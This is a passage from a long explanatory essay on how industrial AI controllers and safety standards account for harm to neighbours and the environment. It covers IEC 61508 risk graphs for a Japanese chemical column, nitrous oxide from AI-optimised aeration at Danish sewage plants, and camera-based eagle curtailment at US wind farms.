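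But the controller still affects how often the safety system has to act. A controller that saved steam by running a column closer to its limits, much as BCOOLER used up spare margin in the cooling water, would trigger the safety functions more often. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the controller reportedly kept the level steadier, which should mean fewer emergencies. The companies' accounts don't include counts of alarms or shutdowns before and after the controller was introduced.

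### Choosing a safety integrity level

The standards define harm broadly. Electropedia's entry for *harm* (2013), taken from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on writing safety standards, covers "physical injury or damage to the health of people" as well as damage to property or the environment. IEC 61508 uses the same definition. The definition does not distinguish between employees and neighbours, and it includes illness, but not a smell that makes people miserable without damaging their health.

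The 2016 guidance applies to safety functions that protect personnel, the general public or the environment. Companies can choose to use it to protect their assets as well. By contrast, the Japanese record describes the controller's own limits only in terms of equipment.

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade for how reliable a safety function must be. For functions that rarely have to act, the grades correspond to these chances of failure:

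| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

One common way to choose the grade is a risk graph, a diagram like a decision tree. In the 2003 edition, a team imagines the plant without the safety function and picks a value for each of four parameters:

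- **Consequence (C)** is the number of people in the danger area when it is occupied, multiplied by their vulnerability, which is roughly the chance that the event kills each of them. The suggested vulnerability is 0.01 for a small release of flammable or toxic material, 0.1 for a large one and 1 for an explosion.
- **Occupancy (F)** is the share of time that people spend in the area. The team has to use the most exposed person rather than an average.
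- **Avoidance (P)** is the chance of escaping the danger if the function fails. The team may pick the favourable value only under strict conditions. For example, staff must normally have over an hour's warning, and there must be an independent way to shut the plant down or get everyone to safety.
- **Demand rate (W)** is how many times a year the event would happen without the function.

Suppose a large toxic release could reach three workers who spend 5% of their shift near the column. With a vulnerability of 0.1, the consequence is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which falls in the third of four classes, and the occupancy is low. If the cloud could also reach 40 residents with the same vulnerability, the consequence is above 4, in the top class. Many residents are at home most of the time, so the occupancy is high, and it's hard to see how the company could promise to evacuate them all. Counting the neighbours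 would therefore push three of the four parameters towards a stricter SIL.

The method allows this, since the consequence covers everyone in the exposed area. But the surrounding text was clearly written with workers in mind. It measures occupancy over "a normal working period", and its examples of people escaping a leak are operations staff.

The 2003 edition describes separate graphs for the environment and for assets, and companies can use them alongside the one for people:

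| Graph | What the consequence classes describe | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | From minor injury to more than one expected death | Used |
| Environment | From a small leak that staff report to management, to lasting damage outside the fence | Not used |
| Assets | Financial loss, including rebuilding and lost production, on a scale that each company sets | Not used |

If one failure could cause several kinds of loss, the team assesses each kind separately and then has to take account of the total. This prevents the trade-offs between limits that DeepThermal's shared budget allowed. Possible damage to an expensive machine can raise the required reliability but can't lower it below the level that the danger to people requires.

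Engineers sometimes worry more about overlooking financial losses than about overlooking harm to people who live nearby. Pearce, Catmur and Stevens (2004), in *Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508*, warn that a team that considers only safety may downgrade a shutdown system that also prevents very costly damage.

### Who calibrates the graph

A risk graph needs calibration before use, which means giving each parameter numerical ranges and deciding which SIL each combination requires. Someone first has to decide how much risk is tolerable. The 2003 edition calls for agreement "at a senior level within the organization taking responsibility for safety", which normally means the operating company's managers. They have to respect the regulator's requirements, and they usually calibrate the graph once and reuse it for similar hazards.

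The team that then applies the graph is likely to include a process specialist, a control engineer, someone from operations management, a safety specialist and someone who has run the process. The list doesn't include a neighbour, which seems right for most of the work, since a resident would have little to add about how often a valve sticks. But the team also has to estimate how many people are in the danger area and when. A resident may know more than any engineer about who is outside the fence, for instance that the field beside the plant fills with children on Saturdays.

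Neighbours have a better claim to a say in the calibration, because that is where the company decides what risk to accept on their behalf. The 2003 edition allows a company to base its safety target on regulations, corporate policy and input from local government, insurers and "concerned parties such as the community". It does not require the company to ask neighbours for input, though the law in some places may.

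Pearce and colleagues found that some companies copied the example graphs straight from the standards, apparently without choosing a tolerable risk at all. Copying is also a bad idea for technical reasons. In *Inclusive and integrated risk assessment, risk management and SIF definition*, de Salis shows that one popular example graph is inconsistent. With the usual numbers, three routes through it represent exactly the same risk, but one leads to no SIL, another to SIL 1 and the third to SIL 2. The introduction to the standard does warn that its examples are only illustrations.

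Even a well-made graph requires a lot of judgement. Pearce and colleagues cite earlier Norwegian work which found that a new team analysing the same system is very likely to reach different SILs. De Salis, who worked at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, writes that quieter team members often have valuable knowledge and need methods that help them share it. The refinery's own graph covers risks to employees and authorised contractors, and its lowest consequence category is serious injury. A graph for the public would need its own calibration, because the UK's tolerable risk for the public differs from that for workers.

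### Tolerable risk for workers and the public

In 2001, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its limits for the yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is normally intolerable for a worker. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. A risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for either. Between those levels, the company must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

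The case for protecting the public more strictly than workers rests mainly on consent. Workers are paid for a job whose dangers they know something about. They get training and protective clothing, and can in principle resign. The neighbours never agreed to the risk, and moving house is harder than changing jobs. People also point out that the public includes children and the sick, and that residents are exposed for longer than a shift. These are weaker reasons for a stricter limit, because a careful estimate of someone's yearly risk already includes their hours of exposure and how likely the exposure is to kill them, so a company that also tightened the limit for these reasons would count them twice.

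On the other hand, consent may mean little in a town with one big employer. A contractor who arrives for a two-week maintenance job may know less about the plant than someone who has lived beside it for 30 years. It also isn't obvious why the factor should be ten. And one can accept some difference but still think that 1 in 1,000 is too high for anybody. If 500 workers all faced that risk, one would die every two years on average. HSE treats the figure as the boundary of intolerable risk, and a company that reduced risk only to that level would not have met its duty.

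The difference can change the equipment a plant needs. Suppose that a column reaches a dangerous state 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, and that someone dies if the safety function then fails. The highest acceptable chance of failure is the tolerable frequency divided by the demand rate:

$$p_{\text{fail}}=\frac{f_{\text{tolerable}}}{f_{\text{demand}}}$$

One hazard should account for only part of a person's total risk, so suppose the company allows it a tenth of HSE's limit. For a worker, the tolerable frequency is then 1 in 10,000 a year, and the function may fail with a probability of 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002, which is SIL 2. For a member of the public, the tolerable frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the permitted probability of failure is 0.0002, which is SIL 3.

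That comparison assumes that the accident is as deadly for the neighbour as for the worker. If the most exposed neighbour lives some distance away and would die in only 1 of 20 such accidents, the function's probability of failure can be as high as 0.00001 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.004. This is still SIL 2, but less demanding than the worker's 0.002. In this example, the public limit makes a difference only if the neighbour's chance of dying is more than a tenth of the worker's. At many plants, the risk to the people who work closest to the danger will therefore determine the SIL, and the function designed to protect them will also protect the neighbours.

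A less visible assumption can matter as much as the choice between worker and neighbour. Wass (2004), in *Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511*, starts from HSE's limit for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 people is unacceptable if it happens more than once in 5,000 years. Wass aims for the middle of the tolerable region and allows such an accident once in 50,000 years. On the usual scale, an accident that kills one-fiftieth as many people may happen 50 times as often, so this target allows one death among a site's personnel every 1,000 years.

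Wass then divides that allowance among the site's hazards. If 100 hazards could each kill one person, each may do so once in 100,000 years; if there are only 10, the limit is once in 10,000 years. These are the same two targets as in the example above, so the assumed number of hazards can move a safety function from SIL 2 to SIL 3 without anyone discussing whom it protects. The method is sound in that a site with more hazards needs better protection from each of them, but undercounting the hazards loosens every target on the site.

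The controller affects this calculation by changing the demand rate. If a new AI controller ran the column nearer its limits and tripled the demand rate to 0.15 a year, meeting the worker's target alone would require a failure probability of about 0.0007. A SIL 2 function would no longer be enough, even though the safety system had not changed. A company that installs such a controller should therefore recheck the demand rates in its old hazard studies.

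### AI in the safety standards

ENEOS Materials kept AI out of the safety system, as the standards have long encouraged. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024), the first international document devoted to the subject, is more open. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The Yokkaichi column is an example of the second case.

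TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not impose requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is intended to add requirements. Both deal mainly with how far engineers can trust a system that contains AI. They build on the existing framework, in which a company first analyses the hazards and sets a tolerable risk. A company that left its neighbours out of those steps would not necessarily notice the omission by following guidance on AI.

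### Harm without an accident

Safety functions prevent events. To choose a SIL, a team estimates how often something would go wrong without the function, which doesn't work for harm that happens while the plant runs as intended. A faint smell every evening has no demand rate in the ordinary sense, and a safety system could end it only by stopping the plant. The environmental graph in the 2003 edition is likewise for "acute environmental loss". It does include foul vapour, but as a cloud that escapes when a gasket blows out.

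A safety system can itself disturb a plant's neighbours. When it shuts down part of a chemical plant, the gas left inside often has to be burned in a flare, a tall stack with an open flame. This can prevent an explosion that would hurt workers, but it exposes neighbours to noise, light and sometimes smoke.

Routine emissions can have a higher expected death toll than a rare major accident. If a plant's everyday emissions give each of a town's 20,000 residents an extra 1 in a million chance of death a year, each person's risk is at HSE's broadly acceptable level, but the expected toll is 0.02 deaths a year, or one every 50 years. An accident that kills 10 people and happens once in 100,000 years has an expected toll of 0.0001 deaths a year, 200 times lower. A hazard team could still spend days on the accident and never discuss the emissions.

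In the 1960s, sulphur dioxide from Yokkaichi's petrochemical complex gave many residents asthma, and in 1972 a court held six companies liable. The pollution came mostly from burning high-sulphur oil during normal operation, so even perfect safety instrumented systems would not have prevented it.

Safety engineers can fairly reply that permits and environmental management should handle this. A permit can cap a yearly total or an hourly average, which suits a steady emission far better than a SIL does. Shutting a plant down whenever someone smells it could also make things worse, because restarting a chemical plant is one of the more dangerous things its staff do. This division of labour is sensible as long as the permit covers the harm and someone checks that the plant complies. Permit limits and compliance checks also protected the neighbours of China's coal plants.

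It may work well for the butadiene column. The two valves control a closed process, so they probably have little direct effect on the air outside the plant, and using less steam normally means burning less fuel. The companies' accounts don't list flaring, odour or permit limits among the controller's constraints, but that omission may be harmless here.

That could change, because the staff at Yokkaichi would like to use the controller next in the polymerisation plant, where butadiene becomes rubber. If its settings there affect how much vapour escapes, a permit will protect the neighbours only if someone measures the vapour and either gives the controller the permit's limit or steps in when emissions get close to it.

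## Sewage treatment: saving electricity and emitting nitrous oxide

Someone would have to measure the escaping vapour at Yokkaichi before the staff could limit it, and sewage treatment plants have the same problem with nitrous oxide (N₂O). This gas warms the climate about 265 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over 100 years. Bacteria in the treatment tanks produce it, and how much they release depends on how the plant supplies them with air. Controllers at these plants usually try to use less air, because blowing it into the tanks takes so much electricity.

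Treatment plants cause about 0.4% of Denmark's greenhouse gas emissions, mainly through nitrous oxide, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Ny kosteffektiv teknologi til måling af klimagas-udledninger fra renseanlæg* (Miljøstyrelsen, 2024). The engineering company Krüger calls the gas the largest single part of the plants' climate footprint.

### What the controller adjusts

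Bacteria remove nitrogen from sewage in two stages. With air, some of them turn ammonium into nitrate. Without air, others turn the nitrate into nitrogen gas, which is harmless. Many plants do both in the same tank by switching the blowers on and off. Aeration accounts for about half of a plant's electricity use, according to Stentoft, Munk-Nielsen and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritize effluent quality, operational costs or global warming?*

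An aeration controller sets when the blowers run, how much air they deliver, or how much oxygen they should maintain in the water. The engineering company Jacobs has put machine-learning models into eight plants. *Development and deployment of data-driven optimization models in full-scale wastewater treatment plants* describes the first deployment, which ran in Tucson, Arizona, from April 2022 to July 2024 and aimed to reduce the aeration power needed for nitrogen removal. *Incremental machine learning and genetic algorithm* describes a tool that searches for the lowest blower airflow that keeps another full-scale plant's treated water within its legal limits. Both papers state a goal of using less air or power, subject to a limit that concerns the water.

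### Permit limits and engineers' limits

Stentoft and colleagues published the complete objective and constraints for a controller at Nørre Snede, a small Danish plant that treats about 1,350 cubic metres a day. They tested it in simulation with the plant's data, and *Smart Wastewater Treatment Aeration for Reducing Operational Costs and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Stentoft, Munk Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a full-scale test at the plant. The controller fits a model of the tank to the last 24 hours of readings, then schedules when to switch the blowers on and off over the next 24.

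| What is limited | Who sets the number | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Average ammonium over 24 hours | Authorities, through discharge rules and permits | Fish and other life in the receiving water |
| Average total nitrogen over 24 hours | Authorities, through discharge rules and permits | The receiving water, where nitrogen feeds algae |
| Shortest and longest time the blowers may stay on or off | Process engineers | The bacteria, and so the treatment itself |

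In Denmark, municipal councils set the conditions in each plant's discharge permit (Heunicke and Perotti, *B 89*, ministerial answer to parliament).

The limits on blower times are hard, because the program can only generate plans that satisfy them. The permit limits are soft, since an unusually heavy load of sewage can make them impossible to meet. DeepMind's BCOOLER likewise guaranteed its limits on settings but not those on readings. At Nørre Snede, however, the permit penalty is so steep that it works almost like a hard limit. It is a very large number multiplied by this factor:

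$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(S-L)}}$$

$S$ is the predicted 24-hour average and $L$ is the limit, both in milligrams of nitrogen per litre. With a limit of 1.5, the factor is 0.007 when $S$ is 1.45, 0.5 when it is 1.5 and 0.993 when it is 1.55.

Even below the limit, the plant pays a tax of 30 kroner per kilogram of nitrogen it discharges. If the controller minimises total cost, the state has set the weight on water pollution through this tax. The designers of the Chinese boiler controller chose the weight on air pollution themselves.

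The permit matters because a controller will use any leeway the permit allows. When Stentoft and colleagues set their controller to minimise electricity use, it kept ammonium as high as the limit allowed. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) describes another simulated plant, where looser water-quality limits led the controller to "ever-cheaper control strategies".

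### How bacteria release the gas

Nitrous oxide can form both with and without air:

1. While the blowers run, bacteria oxidise ammonium to nitrite, and others turn the nitrite into nitrate. Some nitrous oxide forms as a by-product. If ammonium has built up while the air was off, the bacteria convert it faster and can produce more of the gas.
2. If oxygen is low, some of the ammonium-eating bacteria use nitrite in its place, which also produces nitrous oxide.
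3. After the blowers stop, a different group of bacteria breaks nitrate down in stages. Nitrous oxide is the last stage before nitrogen gas.
4. If the air comes back too soon, or the bacteria run out of organic matter to feed on, they don't finish the last stage. Nitrous oxide then stays dissolved in the water.
5. The next burst of air bubbles carries it into the atmosphere.

Switching the air off can therefore reduce emissions or increase them, depending on whether the bacteria have enough time to consume the gas. Researchers also disagree about which step matters most. *Quantification and Analyses of N2O Emission*, by Chen and Sin, attributes most of the gas formed during aeration at Avedøre, a large plant near Copenhagen, to the by-product in step 1. *On-line analysis of N2O isotopic composition during biological nitrogen removal*, a 2026 study of a pilot plant, traced the gas by its isotopes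 and found that most came from the breakdown of nitrite or nitrate, as in steps 2 and 3. The best aeration strategy may well differ between plants.

### One plant, four objectives

Stentoft and colleagues gave their controller four different objectives for the same day in January 2019, with the same permit limits. These are the nitrous oxide emissions they calculated, as the equivalent mass of carbon dioxide:

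| What the controller minimised | Nitrous oxide (kg CO₂e that day) |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen in the discharged water | 69 |
| Electricity | 282 |
| Total cost, including the nitrogen tax | 228 |
| Climate impact | 65 |
| The plant's existing rules, for comparison | 220 |

Minimising electricity use led to more than four times as much nitrous oxide as minimising climate impact, though every version met the permit. Across 51 days spread over the seasons, total greenhouse gas emissions were 42.5% lower under the climate objective than under the electricity objective, and 34.9% lower than under the existing rules.

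The nitrous oxide figures come from a formula based on how fast the bacteria remove ammonium, not from a sensor. The formula leaves out the gas that builds up while the air is off, so the factor of four is uncertain.

A strict permit can make the choice of objective almost irrelevant. With an ammonium limit below 0.8 mg/L, all four versions behaved much alike because meeting the limit left the controller almost no other choices. At Nørre Snede, cleaner water also coincided with lower nitrous oxide emissions.

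Stentoft and colleagues also tried a weighted mixture of cost and climate impact. Compared with minimising cost alone, a weight of about 0.65 on climate cut emissions by 125 kg CO₂e a day and raised costs by about 50 kroner a day. The plant and its customers would therefore pay 400 kroner per tonne, while almost all the benefit would go to other people. Compared with the existing rules, though, weights from 0.2 to 0.75 lowered both costs and emissions.

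### A year of measurements at Avedøre

Avedøre can treat the sewage of about 350,000 people in four parallel reactors. Chen and Sin measured dissolved nitrous oxide in two of the reactors from March 2018 to February 2019 and calculated the emissions from the readings and the airflow. In one reactor, 1.05% of the incoming nitrogen left as nitrous oxide over the year, but the monthly figure ranged from 0.01% to 3.55%. Emissions were high in spring and early summer, as the water warmed, and low in autumn.

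The plant used STAR Control, a conventional system that more than 80 European plants have adopted. It turns the air on and off based on ammonium and nitrate readings. During the worst nitrous oxide peaks, it turned the air back on before the bacteria had finished consuming the gas, and the remainder escaped in the next cycle. This could happen over several consecutive cycles. The system was following its rules, which don't include nitrous oxide. Chen and Sin suggest lengthening the period without air when ammonium and nitrate readings are unusually high, but had not yet tested this.

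The engineers did test the oxygen target in May 2019, lowering it by 0.5 mg/L in one reactor and leaving the other unchanged. The first reactor emitted 60% less nitrous oxide and needed 15% less aeration. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the two reactors had emitted quite different amounts under identical settings. But the difference began to shrink after the engineers restored the old target, which suggests that the lower target was at least partly responsible. Raising the target by the same amount in August 2018 had made no significant difference.

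Other full-scale results are similar. *Nitrous Oxide Emission from Full-Scale Anammox-Driven Wastewater Treatment Systems* cites a conventional plant where oxygen control cut nitrous oxide production through the by-product route by 35%. State of Green, which promotes Danish environmental technology, reports that later strategies at Avedøre cut emissions by 30 to 80% without compromising nitrogen removal. So saving electricity doesn't have to increase nitrous oxide emissions, but a controller designed only to save electricity will avoid an increase only by luck.

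### How little gas cancels a saving

The electricity saving that a rise in nitrous oxide would cancel is

$$\Delta E=\frac{N\,\Delta f\times\tfrac{44}{28}\times 265}{g}$$

Here $N$ is the nitrogen entering the plant, $\Delta f$ is the increase in the share of that nitrogen emitted as nitrous oxide, and $g$ is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The fraction 44/28 converts the mass of nitrogen into the mass of nitrous oxide.

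An imaginary plant receives 1,000 kg of nitrogen and uses 4,000 kWh for aeration each day. At Avedøre's yearly rate of 1.05%, it emits nitrous oxide equivalent to about 4,370 kg of carbon dioxide a day. A new controller cuts the electricity used for aeration by 15%, or 600 kWh a day. At 0.113 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, about the Danish average on the day that Stentoft and colleagues simulated, this avoids 68 kg of carbon dioxide a day.

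An increase in nitrous oxide emissions from 1.05% to 1.066% of the incoming nitrogen would cancel that benefit. A rise to 1.15% would cancel a saving of about 3,700 kWh, nearly all the electricity the blowers use. On a coal-heavy grid that emits 0.8 kg per kWh, the saving avoids more emissions, so nitrous oxide would have to rise by 11% to cancel it.

Claimed climate benefits can therefore be too high or too low because they omit nitrous oxide. *Optimization of denitrification carbon source* (2025) reports that an AI controller avoids 1,741 tonnes of CO₂e a year by using less electricity and fewer chemicals. An extra 6.6 tonnes of nitrous oxide a year would cancel that saving, and a reduction would add to it.

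### Why a limit needs a sensor

Nitrous oxide, like noise at a data centre's fence, can't be a constraint unless the controller has a sensor for it or a model that someone has checked against sensor readings. Chen and Sin note that researchers have seldom checked nitrous oxide models against long records from full-scale plants.

Many plants could instead estimate their emissions by multiplying the incoming nitrogen by a standard percentage. This is good enough for a national inventory but useless for control, because the estimate doesn't change with how the plant runs its blowers. The percentage can be badly wrong, too. Chen and Sin compared their 1.05% with an international default of 0.035%. The current default is 1.6%, about 46 times as high.

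People are also unlikely to notice the omission. Neighbours can smell a badly run sewage plant or see dead fish below its outlet, but they can't detect the nitrous oxide, and its harm is spread over the whole world.

Asking plant staff what limits to set may not help if they have never had a nitrous oxide reading to worry about. The Canadian company RL Core, which applies reinforcement learning to water treatment, agrees hard limits with plant staff before its controller starts running. Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025) gives chemical concentrations, pump speeds and equipment stress as examples. These are sensible limits on things that staff already watch. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports that RL Core's 2026 product also covers aeration and that the company promises lower operating costs.

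### Rules that would require measurement

Denmark's parliament decided to limit nitrous oxide from larger treatment plants, aiming to halve emissions. Under the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Proposals for regulatory methods to reduce nitrous oxide emissions from treatment facilities* (2025), the 89 plants that can serve at least 30,000 people would each begin with one sensor, at a total cost of 7.2 to 13.8 million kroner. A plant that exceeded its limit would add more sensors.

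The proposal would limit yearly nitrous oxide emissions to a share of the incoming nitrogen. A yearly average can hide an hour of high emissions, but it suits nitrous oxide because the climate effect depends on the total. By the proposal's estimate, halving emissions would cost about 40 million kroner if better operation were enough and costs were low, but could cost up to 4.7 billion if plants had to build extra capacity.

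Starting with one sensor is cheap, but its readings may be misleading because the reactors at Avedøre differed so much. A controller that had to meet a limit at one sensor could also reduce emissions in that tank while emissions rose in another. One sensor per aerated tank would cost 17.0 to 45.8 million kroner in total.

Krüger wrote the proposals with another consultancy, NIRAS, and also employs several of the engineers who designed the Nørre Snede controller. The overlap resembles the one behind the Japanese guidelines. This overlap brings expertise, but a company that sells aeration control stands to gain from rules that reward its use.

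The rules were due in 2025, but the agency's report is only a proposal. Miljøstyrelsen's *Udkast til afgrænsningsnotat spildevandsbekendtgørelsen*, a draft note on new Danish wastewater rules, lists the main changes that a revised EU directive requires, and nitrous oxide isn't among them. Denmark could still set a national limit separately.

Some plants are trying to cut nitrous oxide without a legal limit requiring it. The Beaurade plant in Rennes, France, has tested control based on real-time nitrous oxide data, as part of the city's plan to cut greenhouse gases by 42% by 2030. *Cutting Wastewater GHGs*, written by the consultancy Isle Utilities about a trial in its own programme, says that plants can substantially cut both energy use and emissions without necessarily building anything new.

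In Norway, the dispute is about rules that protect the water. In *Norsk Vann*, Danbolt (2026) reports a warning from the Norwegian water association that strict requirements for nitrogen removal would be disproportionately expensive and could cause large greenhouse gas emissions. In *Overlater til kommunene å unngå at renseanlegg blir «klimagassbomber»*, Danbolt (2026) reports the environment agency's reply that municipalities have to take nitrous oxide into account when they choose a removal method. An engineer can enter a nitrogen limit directly into a controller, but can't do the same for nitrous oxide because the duty to take it into account doesn't specify a limit.

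## Wind turbines that stop for eagles

A wind turbine that kills an eagle usually keeps generating power, so the death directly costs the operator almost nothing. Some US wind farms nevertheless use cameras to detect eagles and stop a turbine when an eagle comes too close. Federal law forbids killing an eagle without a permit, even unintentionally, and prosecutors have taken several wind companies to court. An approaching eagle is also easier to detect than the nitrous oxide leaving a sewage tank.

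Wind turbines killed an estimated 270 golden eagles in 2024, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Trump administration to crack down on wind farm developers for eagle deaths* (2025). That is about 0.7% of the roughly 40,000 golden eagles in the United States.

### From a moving object to a stopped turbine

IdentiFlight is a widely studied camera system mounted on towers among the turbines. Fixed wide-angle cameras detect moving objects in the sky, and a pair of high-resolution cameras turns to follow each one. The system calculates the object's distance from the difference between the pair's two images, and its speed and direction from successive positions. Software trained on pictures of birds estimates how likely the object is to be an eagle. The system then automatically signals individual turbines to stop, which the industry calls curtailment.

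McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, describe the rules at Top of the World, a wind farm in Wyoming that Duke Energy ran. Each turbine has two imaginary cylinders around it, one inside the other. From September 2019 the rules for any object that the software was at least 90% sure was an eagle were:

- Inside the inner cylinder, which had a radius of 150 m and a height of 200 m, the turbine always had to stop.
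- Between the two cylinders, it had to stop if the bird's speed and path could bring it to the turbine within 15 seconds.
- Outside the outer cylinder, which had a radius of 350 m and a height of 400 m, it never stopped.

Suppose an eagle flies straight at the turbine at $v$ metres per second, below the top of the inner cylinder, and the time to collision is simply distance divided by speed. The system orders the stop when the distance in metres falls to

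$$d_{\text{stop}}=\max\{150,\ \min(350,\ 15v)\}$$

A bird gliding at 8 m/s triggers the stop at 150 m. The distance rises to 225 m for a bird at 15 m/s and 350 m for one at 25 m/s. Under the first settings, in August 2018, which used radii of 200 and 400 m and a threshold of 10 seconds, the same birds would have triggered it at 200, 200 and 250 m. The changes therefore increased the stopping distance for the two faster birds and reduced it for the slowest. Each wind farm can program its own criteria.

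This is a hard constraint, since the turbine stops even when the wind is strong or the electricity price is high. But it applies only after the software has recognised the bird, so an eagle that the software classifies with 80% confidence has no protection under these rules.

### The cost of stopping

The system also stops turbines unnecessarily. McClure and colleagues report that it often mistakes other large birds for eagles. They also cite earlier work at the site, which found that only 29.5% of the birds that the system classified as eagles and that came within 150 m of a turbine later entered the space the blades sweep. McClure (2021) says the cameras markedly increased the number of stops.

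McClure and colleagues don't report how much energy is lost when turbines stop. A 1.5 MW turbine that would otherwise run at full power loses roughly 75 kWh in a three-minute stop, worth $2.25 at an assumed $30 per megawatt-hour. Ten such stops would take up half an hour, or 2% of the day. Human observers can be more selective. At wind farms in southern Spain, they watch for griffon vultures and order individual turbines to stop. Vulture deaths there initially halved, while output fell by about 0.07%.

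The equipment may cost more than the lost electricity. BirdGuides reports that installation costs £110,000 and maintenance about £6,000 a year, presumably for each tower. With installation spread over 20 years, the total is about £11,500 a year, or roughly $15,000.

### How eagle deaths became the company's problem

Two federal laws protect eagles. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 covers more than 1,000 species and makes killing a protected bird without a permit a misdemeanour, regardless of fault. The Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act, or Eagle Act, covers only those two species. Its criminal penalties apply only if the person acted knowingly or with wanton disregard for the consequences.

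In 2013, Duke Energy's renewables subsidiary became the first wind company convicted under the 1918 law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Utility Company Sentenced in Wyoming for Killing Protected Birds at Wind Projects*, the case concerned the deaths of 14 golden eagles and 149 other protected birds at Top of the World and the nearby Campbell Hill wind farm. Duke agreed to pay $1 million, spend about $600,000 a year on preventing bird deaths, and apply for eagle permits. The government mainly objected that Duke had built the wind farms despite warnings about the birds. The department added that shutting a turbine down is the only proven remedy once it has been built in a place dangerous to birds.

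The following year, the utility PacifiCorp pleaded guilty over the deaths of 38 golden eagles and 336 other birds at two more Wyoming sites and agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

A larger case followed in 2022 against ESI Energy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ESI Energy LLC, Wholly Owned Subsidiary of Nextera Energy Resources LLC* reports that the company acknowledged at least 150 eagle deaths at 50 of its 154 wind farms since 2012. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which issues eagle permits, had advised against building one Wyoming project. It recommended that ESI, if it did build the project, stop the turbines in daylight during certain seasons. ESI built the project and didn't follow that recommendation.

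Prosecutors also argued that ESI had gained an advantage over competitors that changed their operations and paid for permits. A company that voluntarily stops its turbines loses some income, so uneven enforcement puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that keep theirs running.

ESI paid about $8 million in fines and restitution and agreed to spend up to $27 million over five years on preventing eagle deaths, including by shutting turbines down when eagles are more likely to be around (KUNR, 2022). NextEra's president, Rebecca Kujawa, objected that such collisions are unavoidable accidents and that the government shouldn't treat them as crimes. Her objection is fair for any single collision, but weaker when a company's own consultants have forecast the deaths, as they had for the Wyoming project.

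The agreement also makes ESI pay $29,623 for each further eagle killed. On its own, this payment would act like a weight in an objective. If a stop costs $2.25, it is worth making whenever the chance of preventing a death is above about 1 in 13,000. The payment is a weaker reason to buy cameras. Before Top of the World had them, 66 of its turbines killed about 4.5 eagles a year. Preventing all of those deaths would save about $133,000 a year at ESI's rate, enough for roughly nine camera towers. A wind farm that needed more towers would need another reason to buy them, such as fear of prosecution or of losing a permit.

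### What a permit demands

Permits for unintentional eagle deaths, which date from 2009, require an applicant to avoid and minimise deaths "to the maximum extent practicable" and compensate for the rest. They don't set a simple rule that turbines must stop, so the company and the agency have to settle whether curtailment is practicable at a given site.

Since 2024, wind farms in places with less risk to eagles have been able to register for a standard general permit instead of negotiating a specific one. *Interior demands eagle data from wind developers* (Stevenson, Doyle and Storrow, 2025) lists some of the qualifying distances, including at least 2 miles (3.2 km) between any turbine and a golden eagle nest. The agency estimated that more than 80% of existing land-based turbines in the lower 48 states might qualify.

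A general permit lasts up to five years. According to the National Law Review, a company that finds three dead or injured eagles of one species in that time must take the extra measures in its management plan. If it finds a fourth, the wind farm can't have another general permit. The limit therefore depends on how many eagles the company finds.

Permit holders compensate by buying credits for measures that save eagles elsewhere. The August 2026 conditions for specific permits (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2026) require companies that buy credits to do so within 90 days, from an approved provider and in the same management region. A company can thus offset an eagle's death at a turbine by paying for a measure that saves one at, say, a power line many miles away. The camera's rule allows no such exchange, because it requires a stop for each recognised eagle that comes too close.

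Duke began installing cameras at Top of the World in August 2018, before the site had a permit. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Environmental Assessment For the Issuance of an Incidental Eagle Take Permit* followed in 2021. The conviction and the duty to apply for a permit gave Duke strong reasons to act, but neither specified a distance of 350 m or a time of 15 seconds.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

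The Trump administration, which opposes wind power, stopped issuing general eagle permits to wind farms in early 2025. That August, the Interior Department told the Fish and Wildlife Service to refer violations of the Eagle Act for possible penalties, and the agency asked permit holders for their records of dead eagles. Wind companies then complained in court that the agency was penalising them for lacking permits it had refused to process. They also said the agency had stopped sparing companies that followed the best available precautions, and often relied on deaths the companies had reported themselves. If it does rely on those reports, companies have a reason to search less carefully for dead eagles.

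The National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026) reports that permits resumed in January 2026, weeks after the lawsuit began, with 34 issued in two weeks. In April a federal judge blocked five other policies that were holding up wind and solar projects, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration Policies Restricting Wind and Solar Permitting* (2026). E&E News' *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* reports that in June the government dropped its appeal of a separate ruling that struck down its general freeze on wind approvals.

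The legal basis for enforcement has also narrowed. The administration reads the 1918 law as not covering accidental deaths, although Stevenson and colleagues report signs that the administration may make an exception for wind farms. All the convictions above relied on that law, but recent cases use the Eagle Act. Fox News reports a proposed fine of $32,340 on the energy company Ørsted for two bald eagles killed without a permit, or $16,170 each.

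### Whether fewer eagles died

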